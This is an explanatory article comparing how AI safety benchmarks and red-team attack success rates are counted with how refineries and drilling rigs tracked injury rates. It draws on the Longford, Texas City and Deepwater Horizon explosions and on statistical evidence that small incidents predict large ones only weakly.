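# Do AI safety evaluations count individual failures and miss weaknesses in the system?

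## What is the difference between counting failures and assessing a system?

AI safety evaluations test AI systems, today mostly large language models and the products that use them, for behaviour that could cause harm. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run these tests and mostly report a count, such as the share of harmful requests a model answered or the number of incidents on file. Oil and chemical companies once judged their own safety in a similar way, by counting injured workers. BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, and the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in 2010, both had excellent injury records.

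Suppose a refinery records two injuries in a year, a cut hand and a sprained ankle, and has put off inspecting its pipework for three years because inspections stop production. A clerk can count the injuries, but the missed inspections don't affect that count until a pipe bursts. An AI developer can be in a similar position. Suppose testers put 1,000 harmful requests to a model and it answers four. The count is still four if the developer's managers also waive the last round of checks whenever a launch runs late.

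The injuries and the harmful answers are enumerable failures, which are separate events that someone can recognise, score and add up. The missed inspections and the waived checks are systemic weaknesses, which are faults in how parts, people, procedures and incentives fit together. These weaknesses can exist even when every counted event looks good.

### Terms from the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants separate personal safety from process safety. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) treats this as a difference between kinds of hazard. Personal safety covers falls, crushings, electrocutions, vehicle accidents and other hazards that hurt individuals and may have little to do with what the plant makes. Process safety covers the fires, explosions and toxic releases that arise from the processing itself and can kill many people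 at once. Most injuries and deaths at work come from personal safety hazards, so injury statistics mainly reflect how well a company manages those hazards. Hopkins notes that nobody at an airline would use the staff injury rate to judge whether the aircraft are safe to fly.

Front-line workers and supervisors are the main actors in personal safety, while process safety falls largely to senior executives, engineers and managers, according to *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators* (2012) from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents. Both kinds of event can happen in the same place. A fall from a ladder beside a reactor is a personal safety event unless a chemical release caused the fall, according to the *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body.

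*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses "hazard" to mean a condition of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so, such as the corroded pipe before it leaks.

A barrier is any measure meant to prevent a hazard from causing an accident or to limit the damage afterwards. Under the strict definition in the CCPS glossary, a barrier must be able to work on its own, and an auditor must be able to check it. Oil and gas producers use a wider definition, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon (a drilling-industry glossary), that includes operating procedures, parts of the management system and workers' abilities. By the wider definition, a developer's release review and the software filter that screens a model's answers are both barriers.

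A precursor is an event or condition that comes before a larger accident and could have served as a warning. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) uses the term broadly but distinguishes events from underlying conditions. An underlying condition, such as an organisation's culture, can make accidents more likely without being part of any particular accident sequence.

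### How an AI test becomes a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Each item yields a verdict, and the score is usually the share of items the model passed. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent used pass-fail shares as their main or only metric. Benchmarks for agents, models that act through software tools, follow a similar pattern. Of the 40 that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers, 28 score by rule and 34 run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment. A rule might check whether the agent deleted a file it had no permission to touch.

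In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. A red team can report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour, but it need not count anything. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming began mostly as a source of qualitative information, and that one striking failure can prove a weakness exists without any claim about how common it is.

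A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how it usually behaves. Testers might give the model the separate steps of a cyberattack and report the share it completed. A low share is reassuring because it suggests the model is unable to do harm, rather than that it declined to.

An incident database collects reports of things that went wrong in use, and the number of entries depends on where its maintainers set the threshold for inclusion. The National Academy of Engineering wrote that in industrial reporting systems, a high or very precise threshold excludes significant events that nobody anticipated, while a low one gives analysts too many false alarms. It added that a precise definition of what to report may be impossible for new or immature technologies, which arguably still include AI in 2026.

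### Two rates side by side

The best-known industrial count is the recordable injury rate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* gives the formula. Its multiplier of 200,000 is the number of hours 100 employees work at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the result is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year.

| | Recordable injury rate | Attack success rate |
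|---|---|---|
| Formula | recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked | attack goals achieved ÷ attack goals attempted |
| Example | 7 injuries in 400,000 hours | 20 of 100 harmful requests answered, one try each |
| Result | 7 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 3.5 | 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20 |
| What sets the denominator | the hours people actually worked | the testers' choice of requests |

The injury example comes from the Bureau and describes a hypothetical machinery maker with 200 employees. Its rate of 3.5 looks good against the average of 6.5 for firms of similar size. The formula counts only nonfatal cases, so a death at the plant would not change the rate.

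The attack example is close to what Chouldechova and colleagues found when they put 100 malicious requests to a Llama 2 chat model from Meta. They also show that the attack success rate can depend on how many times testers try each request. The rate usually measures the share of harmful requests that succeed, not the share of tries. Huang and colleagues drew 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, for their own attack method. They reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for a rival method that got one final answer per request. If a request has a 1 percent chance of working on any single try, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent. When one success is enough, extra tries can raise the numerator of the attack success rate without increasing its denominator, whereas extra hours of work do increase the denominator of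 the injury rate.

The numerator can also be wrong, because a person or program has to judge each answer. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two models that both give in to half the requests can have measured rates of 0.60 and 0.46, even if the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. This happens when the judge errs in different directions on the two sets of answers. Industrial counts need judgement too. Hopkins describes how the panel that investigated BP after Texas City had to define a fire before anyone could count fires. The definition included a shorted 120-volt switch but excluded a blaze in an office rubbish bin.

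The two rates also differ in how they account for exposure. Hours worked roughly measure how long people spent near the danger, but a list of test requests contains no equivalent. Yu and colleagues suggest correcting for this by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by how often such requests occur in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, answered 4.9 percent of the harmful requests in the hate and toxicity category. Such requests made up 0.14 percent of a sample of real conversations, which gives about 7 harmful answers per 100,000 queries. This figure is closer to an injury rate than the raw benchmark score is, though it still treats every answer in the category as equally bad.

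### Countable or not, component or system

Critics of safety counts often treat two distinctions as one. The first is between what people can usefully count and what they can't. The second is between a component, such as a valve, a worker or a model, and the system it belongs to. Components and systems both have some features that people can usefully count and some that they can't.

| | Component | System |
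|---|---|---|
| Countable | a sprained ankle; a harmful answer | an escape of gas from a pipe; a model release that skipped a required check |
| Hard to count | an odd noise from a pump; a strange reply that fits no scoring category | staff who keep bad news from managers; bonuses that favour speed over inspection |

A gas leak is an example of what engineers call loss of containment, an unplanned release of material from the equipment meant to hold it. The CCPS guide includes materials that are neither toxic nor flammable, such as steam and compressed air, because their escape can still injure people. Each release is a separate event with a time and a quantity, so releases can be counted. CCPS computes their rate with the injury formula, replacing injuries with releases above a set size, so two such releases in 400,000 hours would give 1.0. The rate also reflects the state of the whole plant,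 because design, inspection and operating practice all help keep material inside the pipes. CCPS treats a large release as a sign of weakness in several layers of protection, even when a second system caught the material and nobody was hurt. The problem with injury rates was therefore that the events they counted had little connection to explosions, not that they relied on counting.

Whether something is countable also depends on how often it happens and how widely one looks. Hopkins calls this a zoom effect. A regulator can sensibly compute a death rate for an industry, but a single site may go many years without a death, and there the rate is useless. Some warnings are too odd to count at any scale. Before the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, an unusual cold-temperature incident occurred that managers should have treated as a warning. It would have made a poor indicator,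 Hopkins argues, and it still deserved a response. (Engineers also sort indicators into leading ones, roughly measures of safety work, and lagging ones, measures of failures that have happened. That distinction is separate again, and its boundary is disputed.)

On the other axis, Kroll and colleagues classify benchmark scores as properties of components. They consider good scores necessary but not sufficient to establish safety, because accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. One of their examples is the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. By their account, investigators found no component that had failed and no operator who had departed from procedure, and the accident came from interactions between parts working as their designers had imagined.

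The classification doesn't quite fit some AI tests. A red team that attacks a finished product, with its filters and hidden instructions in place, tests more than a model. But Kroll and colleagues define an AI system much more broadly, to include the review and approval procedures, the incentives and the people who use the product. Attacking the product leaves most of these untested.

### Three claims in one complaint

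The complaint that AI evaluations count failures and miss the system contains three claims, which call for different evidence.

One can test the claim that evaluations leave out systemic weaknesses by comparing what they measure with what investigators later find behind real incidents. Such an omission is not necessarily a fault. An eye test leaves out hearing, which does no harm as long as nobody treats the result as evidence about hearing.

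The misreading claim is that people see a good score and conclude that the system is sound. There is direct evidence that this happened at BP. In a statement published in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the investigating panel wrote that the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of how well it was managing process safety. An advisory from the US Department of Energy (2007) described the resulting confidence as false. The panel's own report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) adds that even a long period without a process accident can breed complacency. For AI, Kroll and colleagues assert that the field treats benchmarks "as safety". Showing this requires evidence of what executives, regulators and customers concluded from a score, and what they approved because of it.

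The diversion claim is that scores draw effort away from whatever they leave out. This could happen even if everyone read the scores correctly, because people work on what others measure and reward. The CSB found that rewards for personal safety at BP overshadowed attention to major accident hazards. Hopkins describes a subtler version, in which managers whose pay or praise depends on an indicator have a reason to improve the indicator itself. A manager whose target is the number of staff trained can reach it in good conscience by shortening the course. Yu and colleagues see a similar risk in AI, that people will fixate on a set of unchanging safety metrics. Evidence for diversion would come from budgets and staff time, and from whether work on the release process shrinks as work on the benchmark grows.

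## How did sites with excellent injury records come to explode?

Most of the evidence that companies misread injury counts comes from investigations of explosions. The best-documented cases are a gas plant in Australia, a refinery in Texas and a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. All three had good injury records, but people at each site knew of problems that the records did not reflect.

### Longford, 1998

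On 25 September 1998, a vessel fractured at Esso's Longford gas plant in Victoria, Australia, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded and burned. Two employees died and eight were seriously injured. According to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, the accident affected about 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses.

Esso judged safety by its lost-time injury rate, which counts injuries that keep someone off work. Andrew Hopkins calls that rate "impeccable" in *Thinking about process safety indicators*. Hopkins (2003) traced the explosion to the lack of engineers on site, which the rate could not measure. Operators coped as best they could and routinely ran the plant with alarms active, until the alarms stopped meaning much to them. One operator then made an error with a bypass valve. In the events that followed, a heat exchanger became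 extremely cold, and nobody was there to warn the operators against letting warm oil back into it.

Esso blamed its workers for the Longford explosion, in particular the operator at the control panel. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported that Victoria's Royal Commission rejected that account and found that the company had not systematically assessed the plant's risks. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999) described the accident as due primarily to a failure of management. Operators knew that the alarms kept sounding, but the Commission concluded that they, their supervisors and senior managers all lacked the knowledge to deal with what happened. Everyone could see the injury record, though, because boards at the plant displayed the number of days since the last lost-time injury, according to a second-hand account of Hopkins's evidence to the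 Commission in Green Left's *Lessons of the Longford gas explosion*.

### Texas City, 2005

BP acquired the Texas City refinery, its largest, when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On 23 March 2005, after a month of maintenance, operators there were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs what happened. For more than three hours, the operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower without letting any out. At 1:04 pm the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed through relief valves into a drum and shot out of its stack, which opened straight to the air. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors who were working in and around temporary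 trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum, and injured 180 other people.

Eight months earlier, in July 2004, the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to the visiting chief executive of BP's refining and marketing business. The refinery had already had two major accidents that year. In March a pipe with thinning walls ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, and in May a contractor died in a fall inside a tower. In September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

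The way injury rates are calculated helps explain how a site could have three deaths and still report good figures. A fire that hurts nobody adds nothing to the rate. BP's version of the formula, unlike the official one, included deaths, but it counted each death as one injury, the same as a cut that needed stitches. In a workforce of 1,800 people, roughly the number BP employed at Texas City, each extra case, fatal or not, raises the annual rate by about 0.06.

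#### What was getting worse

Other counts at the refinery were getting worse. Losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, according to data that BP gave the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker Panel). None of BP's four other US refineries, all much smaller than Texas City, recorded more than about 100 in any year from 2000 to 2005. Greater willingness to report is unlikely to explain the rise, because the refinery's own plan for 2005 listed as a risk that people were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences".

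The refinery was also falling behind on process safety actions, the repairs, studies and other tasks that audits and investigations had called for. Managers aimed to close 90 percent of them. They closed 95 percent in 2002 but 79 percent in 2004. At the end of 2004, the closure rate for actions from incident investigations was only 33 percent. The refinery's process safety manager blamed the bonus formula, because BP had removed the closure rate from it in 2003. This is the closest the case comes to direct evidence for the diversion claim. The timing fits, but this is one manager's explanation, and the refinery was also short of money and often changing leaders in those years.

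In August 2004 the process safety manager showed colleagues that process safety accidents had cost Texas City $136 million so far that year, over 90 percent of the total for all BP's refining. Over five years, its share was 45 percent. The manager said process safety was easy to ignore because the accidents, though severe, were infrequent.

The Baker Panel reported one contrary figure, a fall in overdue inspections at Texas City from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,788 in 2004. The two totals are not really comparable, since the refinery had no figure for pressure vessels in 2002 and did not track whole piping systems at all. Still, an executive who looked only at these totals would have seen a modest improvement.

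The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the tower's stack. The refinery had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range that the level gauge could measure. Operators did not report these episodes, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

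#### Who knew

Many people knew that the refinery was in poor condition. In 2002 a new director, who thought its equipment and infrastructure were "in complete decline", ordered a study. The study found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and many overdue inspections, and it warned of a possible major accident. It also called the refinery's personal safety performance excellent. Executives in London received the study. A follow-up analysis the same year found that total maintenance spending had fallen 41 percent between 1992 and 1999 and linked the refinery's problems to those cuts.

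By November 2004, managers were showing supervisors a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work", along with photographs of the 23 people who had died there since 1974. Consultants who assessed the site's culture that winter found that staff were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

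Injury rates had the most influence higher up the company. BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. They had a warning about the site, but misread the improved injury rates as a reason not to act on it.

BP had reason to know that injury figures could mislead. After three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, it told the British safety regulator that figures for days away from work could give "a false sense of security". In 2004 three of its process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article making much the same point. The Baker Panel found that in 2003 corporate safety staff had told a committee of BP's board that the company would start monitoring losses of containment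 and overdue inspections. The next year's report to the committee contained neither. Managers had also combined much of the refineries' data before it reached executives, which made trends at individual sites harder to spot.

The Panel based its finding that BP misread its injury rates on the measures in BP's internal reports and on interviews with corporate managers, who had relied mainly on those rates to monitor process safety. Even the refining business's safety report for 2005, the year of the explosion, tracked eight measures, four covering deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents and four covering the environment. BP did not ask the Panel to establish why the tower overflowed, so the finding concerns how the company understood risk, not what caused this accident. The Panel also thought that BP was far from alone in relying on injury rates, which were the only safety figures that the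 federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required companies to record.

OSHA used the same injury figures to choose which workplaces to inspect. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, this focus on sites with high injury rates drew attention away from rare catastrophes. OSHA inspectors had visited Texas City several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising that a major accident was likely. After the explosion they found 301 wilful violations.

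#### What BP rewarded

Under the bonus plan at Texas City, cost measures made up 50 percent of the score and safety 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004 the safety portion depended entirely on the recordable injury rate. Managers' performance contracts covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents but included no measure of process safety. In 2004 the refinery expanded a programme in which staff watched each other work and noted unsafe acts. They logged 48,000 observations that year, but the programme rarely dealt with equipment or management. After the year in which three people died, the refinery's top manager thanked supervisors for work that had led the London office to raise the site's bonus scores.

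Better indicators alone might not have prevented the explosion. Late in 2004, BP's refining leaders asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005. The refinery's top manager had the right information and argued that the cut was too deep given the state of the plant, but won back less than half of it. A good injury record made it easier to justify refusing the rest, but BP was also under pressure to cut costs for reasons unrelated to how it measured safety.

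### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing work on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed most of its crew. The crew was preparing to close the well until BP needed it, which involved replacing heavy drilling mud, whose weight helped hold down the oil and gas, with lighter seawater. With the mud partly gone, oil and gas flowed up to the rig and exploded. Eleven people died and 17 were injured.

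The rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, according to NASA's *February Is For Remembrance*, a safety message to the agency's staff. Transocean's overall record was worse. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that the company had four deaths in the first ten months of 2009, and that its injury rate of 0.85 missed its target of less than 0.82. The report also quotes a July 2010 message to employees in which BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, wrote that injuries and deaths had been on a downward trend and called the accident "a terrible exception". The accident was not an exception to that trend, because those figures did not measure the risk of an explosion.

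No steadily worsening trend stands out at Macondo as it does at Texas City, but there was a precursor. On 8 March the well had kicked, meaning oil or gas had entered it unexpectedly. In an interview after the disaster, BP's manager for the well described the crew's response to that kick as "very poor". Transocean crews in other parts of the world had also been slow to notice kicks. The company had investigated several such incidents, but improvements from those investigations had not reached the Gulf of Mexico.

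Well before the accident, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, had doubts about the company's safety metrics. In September 2009 he wrote to senior managers that the leading indicators they reported were "all just different incident metrics". He suggested asking each rig's manager how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion. He expected every manager to answer zero at first, and thought the useful conversation would start when someone asked how they knew.

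#### BP's table for 2009

By 2009 BP was collecting process safety figures for its Gulf of Mexico operations in an internal report called the Maroon Book. A selection of its rows shows which ones had numbers.

| Indicator | BP's label | Reported for 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | lagging | 0 |
| Recordable injury frequency | lagging | 0.9 BP staff, 0.54 contractors |
| Losses of containment | lagging | 26 BP, 2 contractors |
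| Flammable gas releases | lagging | 11 BP, 0 contractors |
| Overdue plant inspections and tests | leading | no number |
| Major accident risk assessments completed | leading | no number |
| Actions from those assessments closed | leading | no number |

This was some improvement on Texas City, because the table now included losses of containment as well as injuries. The gaps were in the rows managers could have used to check whether preventive work was getting done. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board slightly overstated the case when it wrote that the leading indicators had no reported data at all, because the table gives a figure of nine for reports on lessons from serious incidents. Its stronger criticism is that no row covered kicks, although several Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced them. Senior executives and the company's board received a second report every quarter, but it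 set no targets against which they could judge the numbers.

Process safety also did not count toward the pay of the people responsible for drilling. A former BP vice president of drilling testified that there was "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009. The vice president at the time of the accident told investigators that his performance contract had several goals for containing costs and none for process safety.

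#### The cards and the visit

Transocean required everyone on its rigs to fill in an observation card every day, describing something safe or unsafe that a colleague had done. The cards mainly captured what was easy to see, such as when one crew member entered an area without safety glasses. Nobody can see from the deck whether the seal at the bottom of a well is holding.

Crew members told investigators that the daily quota also produced pointless observations, which buried the serious ones, and that safety meetings dealt with how many cards people had handed in rather than what was written on them. Some hesitated to write about a colleague because they had seen people lose their jobs over a card. The number of cards could therefore look good while the information in them got worse.

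Executives from BP and Transocean were on the rig on the day of the blowout, partly to celebrate its injury record and to pass on lessons from an injury on another rig. One of the main purposes of their tour was to stress the importance of safety. Four of them arrived about seven hours before the explosion, and during those hours the well showed several signs that oil and gas were flowing into it, according to Hopkins (2011) in *Management Walks Arounds*. Hopkins argues that the visitors paid almost no attention to the safety-critical work going on around them, and that they would almost certainly have stopped the job if they had.

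The first part of that argument is easier to accept than the second, because the crew whose job was to watch the well did not stop work either, and visitors might have hesitated to overrule them. But the tour does show where senior people thought they should look for safety. Hopkins notes in *Management walk-arounds* that some companies write a required number of such visits into senior managers' performance agreements, so visits can also become something to count.

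#### Transocean's bonuses

Safety accounted for 20 percent of Transocean's executive bonuses, financial results for 70 percent, and building new rigs for the rest. The safety part depended on the injury rate, a score for how badly each incident could have hurt people, and the number of dropped objects that could have killed or seriously injured someone. None of these measures dealt specifically with process safety.

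In 2010, when 11 people died on Deepwater Horizon, the formula produced a safety payout of 115 percent. Transocean's injury rate was 0.74, down from 0.85 in the first ten months of 2009. The drilling industry usually includes deaths in this rate, but 11 deaths make little difference when divided by the hours worked across a company's whole fleet. A board committee used its discretion to set the injury-rate component to zero because of the deaths, which reduced the payout to 67.4 percent. Transocean still called 2010 its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, its chief executive apologised and the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

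The committee could see that the formula's result was absurd because the disaster had already happened. In 2009, the same formula would not have revealed any problem with how the company controlled its wells.

### Other accidents on the Board's list

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board groups Texas City and Deepwater Horizon with five other accidents at American plants with good injury records. It investigated several of these, but the Phillips explosion happened before the board began work, so those findings come from OSHA.

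| Site | Accident | Injury record |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips chemical plant, Texas | 1989: explosions and fires killed 23 | several million hours worked without a lost-time injury |
| Valero McKee refinery, Texas | 2007: fire seriously burned 4 | low recordable injury rate |
| Bayer CropScience, West Virginia | 2008: explosion killed 2 and injured 8 | low recordable injury rate |
| CITGO refinery, Corpus Christi, Texas | 2009: major fire and release of hydrofluoric acid | national safety award in 2010 for its 2009 injury rate |
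| Tesoro refinery, Washington State | 2010: explosion and fire killed 7 | the same national award, a few weeks before the explosion |

CITGO's award covered the year of its fire. Investigators found that missing or ineffective safety work lay behind most of these accidents, and an injury rate doesn't measure that kind of safety work. Phillips had not analyzed its process hazards, and Bayer had started up new equipment without a safety review and with poorly trained staff. At Tesoro, people had come to treat hazardous leaks as normal.

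### How investigators came to these cases

Every site in this history was included because something went badly wrong there. A single explosion at a site with a good injury record is enough to disprove the belief that such a record guarantees safety from explosions, but these cases don't show how often good records and serious danger occur together.

Such a list can be misleading. Suppose that 80 refineries out of 100 have good injury records and a 1 percent chance of exploding each year, while the other 20 have bad records and a 2 percent chance. Over ten years, we would expect about eight explosions in the first group and four in the second. Two-thirds of the explosions would happen at refineries with good records, even though those refineries were half as likely to explode. Anyone who studied only the explosions might conclude that good injury records were worthless, or even a bad sign.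 To find out whether injury records predict explosions, a researcher would also have to count the award-winning refineries that never exploded and the refineries with poor records that did.

Hindsight also affects how the warnings look. The Chemical Safety Board reviewed 30,000 documents for Texas City, and investigators who know what to look for are likely to find someone in that many documents who predicted trouble. A similar search at a refinery that never exploded might turn up worrying audits too. The Baker Panel came close to making that comparison when it examined all five of BP's US refineries. It found significant process safety problems at every one, though only Texas City had suffered a disaster on this scale. The refinery at Toledo, Ohio, had 99 losses of containment in 2005, more than five times as many as any other refinery in the group except Texas City, and the number had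 been rising since 2003.

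## Do frequent small failures predict rare large ones?

The idea that frequent small failures predict rare large ones is almost a century old. A few researchers have tested it by comparing chemical plants, airlines and mines that had major accidents with others that did not.

### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich published a study of workplace accidents in 1931, after working with around 1,500 organisations. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he put the ratio at one major injury to 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. These numbers form a triangle, with the major injury at the top and the harmless accidents at the bottom. The safety consultant Lynn Dunlop writes in *Beyond the safety triangle* that nobody can now check the numbers, because the insurance data behind them are no longer available.

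Modern figures are broadly similar. Most countries' accident statistics, including the EU's, contain far more minor accidents than fatal or disabling ones, according to *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015). But this ratio doesn't show that preventing minor accidents will prevent major ones, which would require the two to have similar causes. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) treats the ratio and the similarity of causes as separate tenets that later writers drew from Heinrich's work.

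Andrew Hale, a safety scientist at Delft University of Technology, argues that many readers wrongly took the triangle to mean that minor accidents are precursors of major ones. Hale accepts that they sometimes are. If an object falls from a crane, it may kill someone, graze them or miss, and the cause is the same in all three cases. But at chemical plants, most injuries that keep people off work come from walking around the site or from transport collisions, according to research that Dunlop cites. Hale doubts that the industry will prevent many disasters by "encouraging people to hold the handrail".

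Suppose a chemical plant has 100 injuries in a year, 96 from walking and driving and 4 from leaks. A safety campaign halves the walking and driving injuries to 48, while injuries from leaks double to 8. The total falls to 56, so the plant reports a 44 percent improvement even though its most dangerous problem got worse.

Dunlop also quotes a warning that minor and severe injuries have different causes, and says Heinrich wrote it 50 years after the triangle. Heinrich died in 1962, so a later editor probably wrote it. The warning has had limited effect. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues write in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (2019) that people still treat occupational accident rates as a sign of process safety, although academics have questioned this since the Second World War.

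### How many events make a rate

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins says that a count of events can indicate how well people are managing safety only if the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. When events are rarer, a single one does not show that safety has got worse. A death rate can therefore be useful for an industry but not for a single site, which is known as the zoom effect.

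The same effect applies to explosions. A refinery with a 1 percent chance of a major explosion each year has a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. If its risk doubled to 2 percent, the chance would still be 82 percent, so ten years without an explosion would be weak evidence that a refinery had the lower risk. Across 100 such refineries, the same doubling would raise the expected number of explosions in a decade from 10 to 20. If the risk had not changed, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance of 20 or more. A regulator with records from all 100 refineries could therefore notice a change that an operator could not detect from the explosions at one refinery.

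To track its safety, a site has to count something more frequent than major accidents. BP's internal inquiry into Texas City similarly recommended measuring "relevant, more frequent incidents". The incidents have to be relevant as well as frequent. Injuries at Texas City were frequent enough to give a rate, but they had little to do with explosions.

Even for frequent events, a rate is less precise than its decimal places suggest. Five recordable injuries in a million hours, about a year's work for 500 people, give a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours. If injuries occur independently, the number in a given year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. A site that expected 1.6 injuries would have a 2.5 percent chance of recording five or more, and one that expected 11.7 would have a 2.5 percent chance of recording five or fewer. The 95 percent interval is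 therefore 1.6 to 11.7 injuries, or a rate of about 0.3 to 2.3. Fifty injuries in ten million hours also give a rate of 1.0, but the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.3.

By this calculation, many of the rate changes that companies celebrate or regret could be due to chance. Transocean's rate fell from 0.85 in the first ten months of 2009 to 0.74 in 2010. To distinguish a drop of that size from chance at the usual 95 percent level, the company would have needed about 100 million hours of work in each period, or as much as 50,000 full-time employees work in a year.

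*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined the recordable injury rate using 17 years of data. It concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random, and that using the rate to compare companies, projects or teams is statistically invalid in nearly every practical case. It also advised against reporting the rate to several decimal places. Injuries still have causes, such as wet floors, but whether a site records three or six in a year can depend mostly on luck.

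### Chemical plants, airlines and mines

*Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) is the most direct test of the belief that misled BP. US facilities that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals must report their accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency. The paper matches those reports with injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for 1996 to 2000, and 1,086 facilities had both.

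Fifty-three of these facilities had reported a serious chemical accident, meaning one that caused a death, environmental damage, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, or at least $100,000 of property damage. They averaged 2.62 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, 24 percent lower than the average of 3.46 at the other facilities.

The kind of work a facility does probably explains the link between low injury rates and chemical accidents. Poultry processors have many injuries but store relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries but store more of these chemicals. Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each facility a hazard score based on how many dangerous chemicals it held and how far the amount of each exceeded the legal reporting threshold. After adjusting for this score, they found no statistically significant link between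 injury rates and either serious accidents (p = 0.091) or chemical accidents that injured someone (p = 0.14). A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if no link existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

Weak evidence suggested that facilities with more than 10 injuries a year per 100 workers also had more chemical accidents that hurt people. Double counting may explain part of this, since a worker burned in a chemical accident also adds to the injury rate. The researchers concluded that their data gave no support for treating a low injury rate as enough to show a low risk of major accidents, and limited support for treating a high rate as a warning sign. With only 53 facilities in the serious group, they could easily have missed a moderate link, though they would have been less likely to miss a very strong one.

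Someone comparing AI products could make the same mistake. A coding agent with access to a company's servers might give fewer offensive answers than a chatbot for teenagers but still be able to do far more damage to the company.

#### Airlines

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang looked for a similar link among large US airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured the risk of death as the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight dies. They weighted each fatal accident by the share of passengers killed, so a crash that killed one in five counted as 0.2. They compared this risk with each airline's rate of nonfatal events per 100,000 departures, from January 1990 to March 1996.

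| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rise together in an exact straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. All four correlations are negative, so airlines with more nonfatal events tended to have a lower risk of death.

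This is weak evidence that minor trouble makes an airline safer. Fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can greatly change an airline's measured risk. From 1987 to 1996, USAir's risk of death was about five times that of the other long-established national airlines, but in the previous decade it had been about a fifth of theirs. Barnett and Wang calculated that if all these airlines were equally safe, there would be an 11 percent chance of one having as large a share of the losses as USAir did. If the number of deaths is too noisy to show which airlines are safer, it can't show much about what predicts safety either. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance.

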